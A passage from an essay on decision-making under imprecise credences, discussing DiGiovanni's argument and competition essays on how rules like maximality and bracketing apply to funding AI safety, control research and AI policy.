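Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin, and your credence in some unrelated claim ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. At first, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. Your friend, who knows whether the claim is true, then tells you that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. Your credence in heads should now match your credence in the claim, so it also ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. The range would be the same if your friend had told you the opposite. A bet that pays $3 on heads and costs you $2 on tails was worth 50 cents before your friend spoke, and is now worth anything from −$1 to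 +$2. So you know in advance that you will lose your definite reason to bet, whatever your friend says.

DiGiovanni's own doubts are about how learning affects the learner and other people. Someone who spends an evening thinking about which projects would help the far future may become attached to one and end up doing something worse than she would have otherwise. If she saves her money for a better opportunity, other donors may copy her and fail to fund an urgent project that would have done a great deal of good. DiGiovanni accepts that these effects sound like quibbles, but he thinks we dismiss them because we give too much weight to the effects we intend.

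The commenter replies that learning is worthwhile as long as our future selves are similar enough to us. This seems right for most private study. An evening's reading is unlikely to make someone's judgment worse, and if it doesn't usually do so in medicine or engineering, we need a reason to expect it in altruism. But DiGiovanni needs only that we can't compare learning's benefits with its side effects precisely enough when either could influence a lock-in, and this could be true even if learning usually goes well.

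Another of his points is harder to answer. Suppose research would lead a woman to a project whose value ranges from +1 to +10, and without the research she would do something whose value ranges from −100 to +100. The project is definitely better than doing nothing, but it isn't definitely better than what she would have done otherwise. Maximality therefore gives her no reason to do the research, even though the search would succeed.

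Larger-scale capacity-building includes building a movement, spreading altruistic values, and gaining influence over how governments and companies use AI. Its side effects are more obvious. Brian Tomasik suggests that promoting peace, reflection and good institutions would have been close to the best choice for an altruist in 1800. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for doing the same today, but points out that stable, prosperous societies also built factory farms, so the conclusion depends on whether we count animals. An influential movement might also draw attention to a dangerous technology.

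Some research gives usable feedback long before any lock-in. DiGiovanni suggests comparing how forecasting methods perform in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates. If a method remained accurate in fields with many such surprises, we would have more reason to trust it on AI. If every method failed there, that would support his argument. Either result would help someone choose between AI projects, though neither would show how well a method works over a million years.

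### What different decision rules recommend

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose a donor compares each of three projects with doing nothing (the figures are invented). Here, the precise rule uses the middle of each range as its best guess, and the bracketing rule treats the far future as a single beneficiary.

| | Blocking AI-assisted fraud | Control research | A treaty with well-understood effects |
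|---|---|---|---|
| Effect over the next decades | +10 | −5 | −5 |
| Far effect | −1,000 to +1,000 | −1,000 to +2,000 | +100 to +1,000 |
| Precise expected value | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Maximality | Either is permissible | Either is permissible | Accept |
| Bracketing | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| Next decades only | Accept | Reject | Reject |

No rule here rejects the project to block fraud, which is justified by preventing harm to people alive now. But maximality also permits doing nothing, so not every rule favors the project. A donor who uses precise probabilities would reject it if her best guess about its far effect were below −10. The treaty is the only project that maximality requires, because its effect is positive throughout the range. Few real AI policies have evidence that strong.

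DiGiovanni describes what each way of rejecting his argument would mean in practice. People who accept bracketing should arguably put near-term causes first. People who think we can always form a best guess about total consequences should look for projects that still seem best after accounting for as many strange and distant considerations as they can, rather than simply returning to the usual AI projects. Those who accept most of his argument but make an exception for cautious measures, such as saving resources, should prefer those measures to popular projects that depend on arbitrary guesses.

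Two of the winning essays in the competition propose ways to get more guidance out of imprecise credences. Magnus Vinding suggests judging how strongly the evidence favours one option instead of asking only whether every probability function agrees. One formula Aldred and Tremlett describe divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half their combined width. Compared with doing nothing, the fraud project scores 0.01, control research 0.33, and the treaty 1.2. Vinding thinks that saving flexible resources and doing research to improve our estimates may do well by such a measure. Clifton, one of the judges, doubts that such a measure would help much, because we don't know where our ranges begin and end.

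Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, points out that randomising can beat an option that maximality would otherwise permit. In the earlier example, A was worth 10 on one probability function and 0 on the other, B was worth 0 and 10, and C was worth 4 on both. A coin toss between A and B is worth 5 on both functions, so it is definitely better than C. This is a good reply to the claim that we can never prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, but it doesn't tell us whether A is better than B. Clifton's example of staying at an AI company or campaigning for a pause was a response to Thornley's essay. He thinks that being best on one set of probabilities is only weak support for an action that looks terrible on another.

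The near-term case for AI safety counts only people alive today, so it doesn't depend on the far future. On Greaves and MacAskill's minimum figures, spending $1 billion lowers the risk of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If that catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is between 4 and 17 times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life with bednets. But if the starting risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, and the spending reduces it by the same proportion, the cost per life falls to $1,250, which is within GiveWell's range.

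A short horizon doesn't remove the need for steering. If control research might raise the risk of a takeover that would kill people now alive, as DiGiovanni's ranges allow, even someone who ignores future generations can't be sure that the research helps. She can get better evidence about measures against harms that already happen, such as fraud and cyberattacks, because researchers can compare the number of victims with and without a measure.

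The rules may also disagree about pacing frontier AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a one-year slowdown delays medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. Someone who counts only people now alive should accept the slowdown if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.0075 percentage points, and reject it otherwise. Someone who has precise probabilities and expects a long, good future would accept it for a far smaller reduction. Under maximality, she would have a definite answer only if she could also show that the slowdown doesn't make a bad lock-in more likely.
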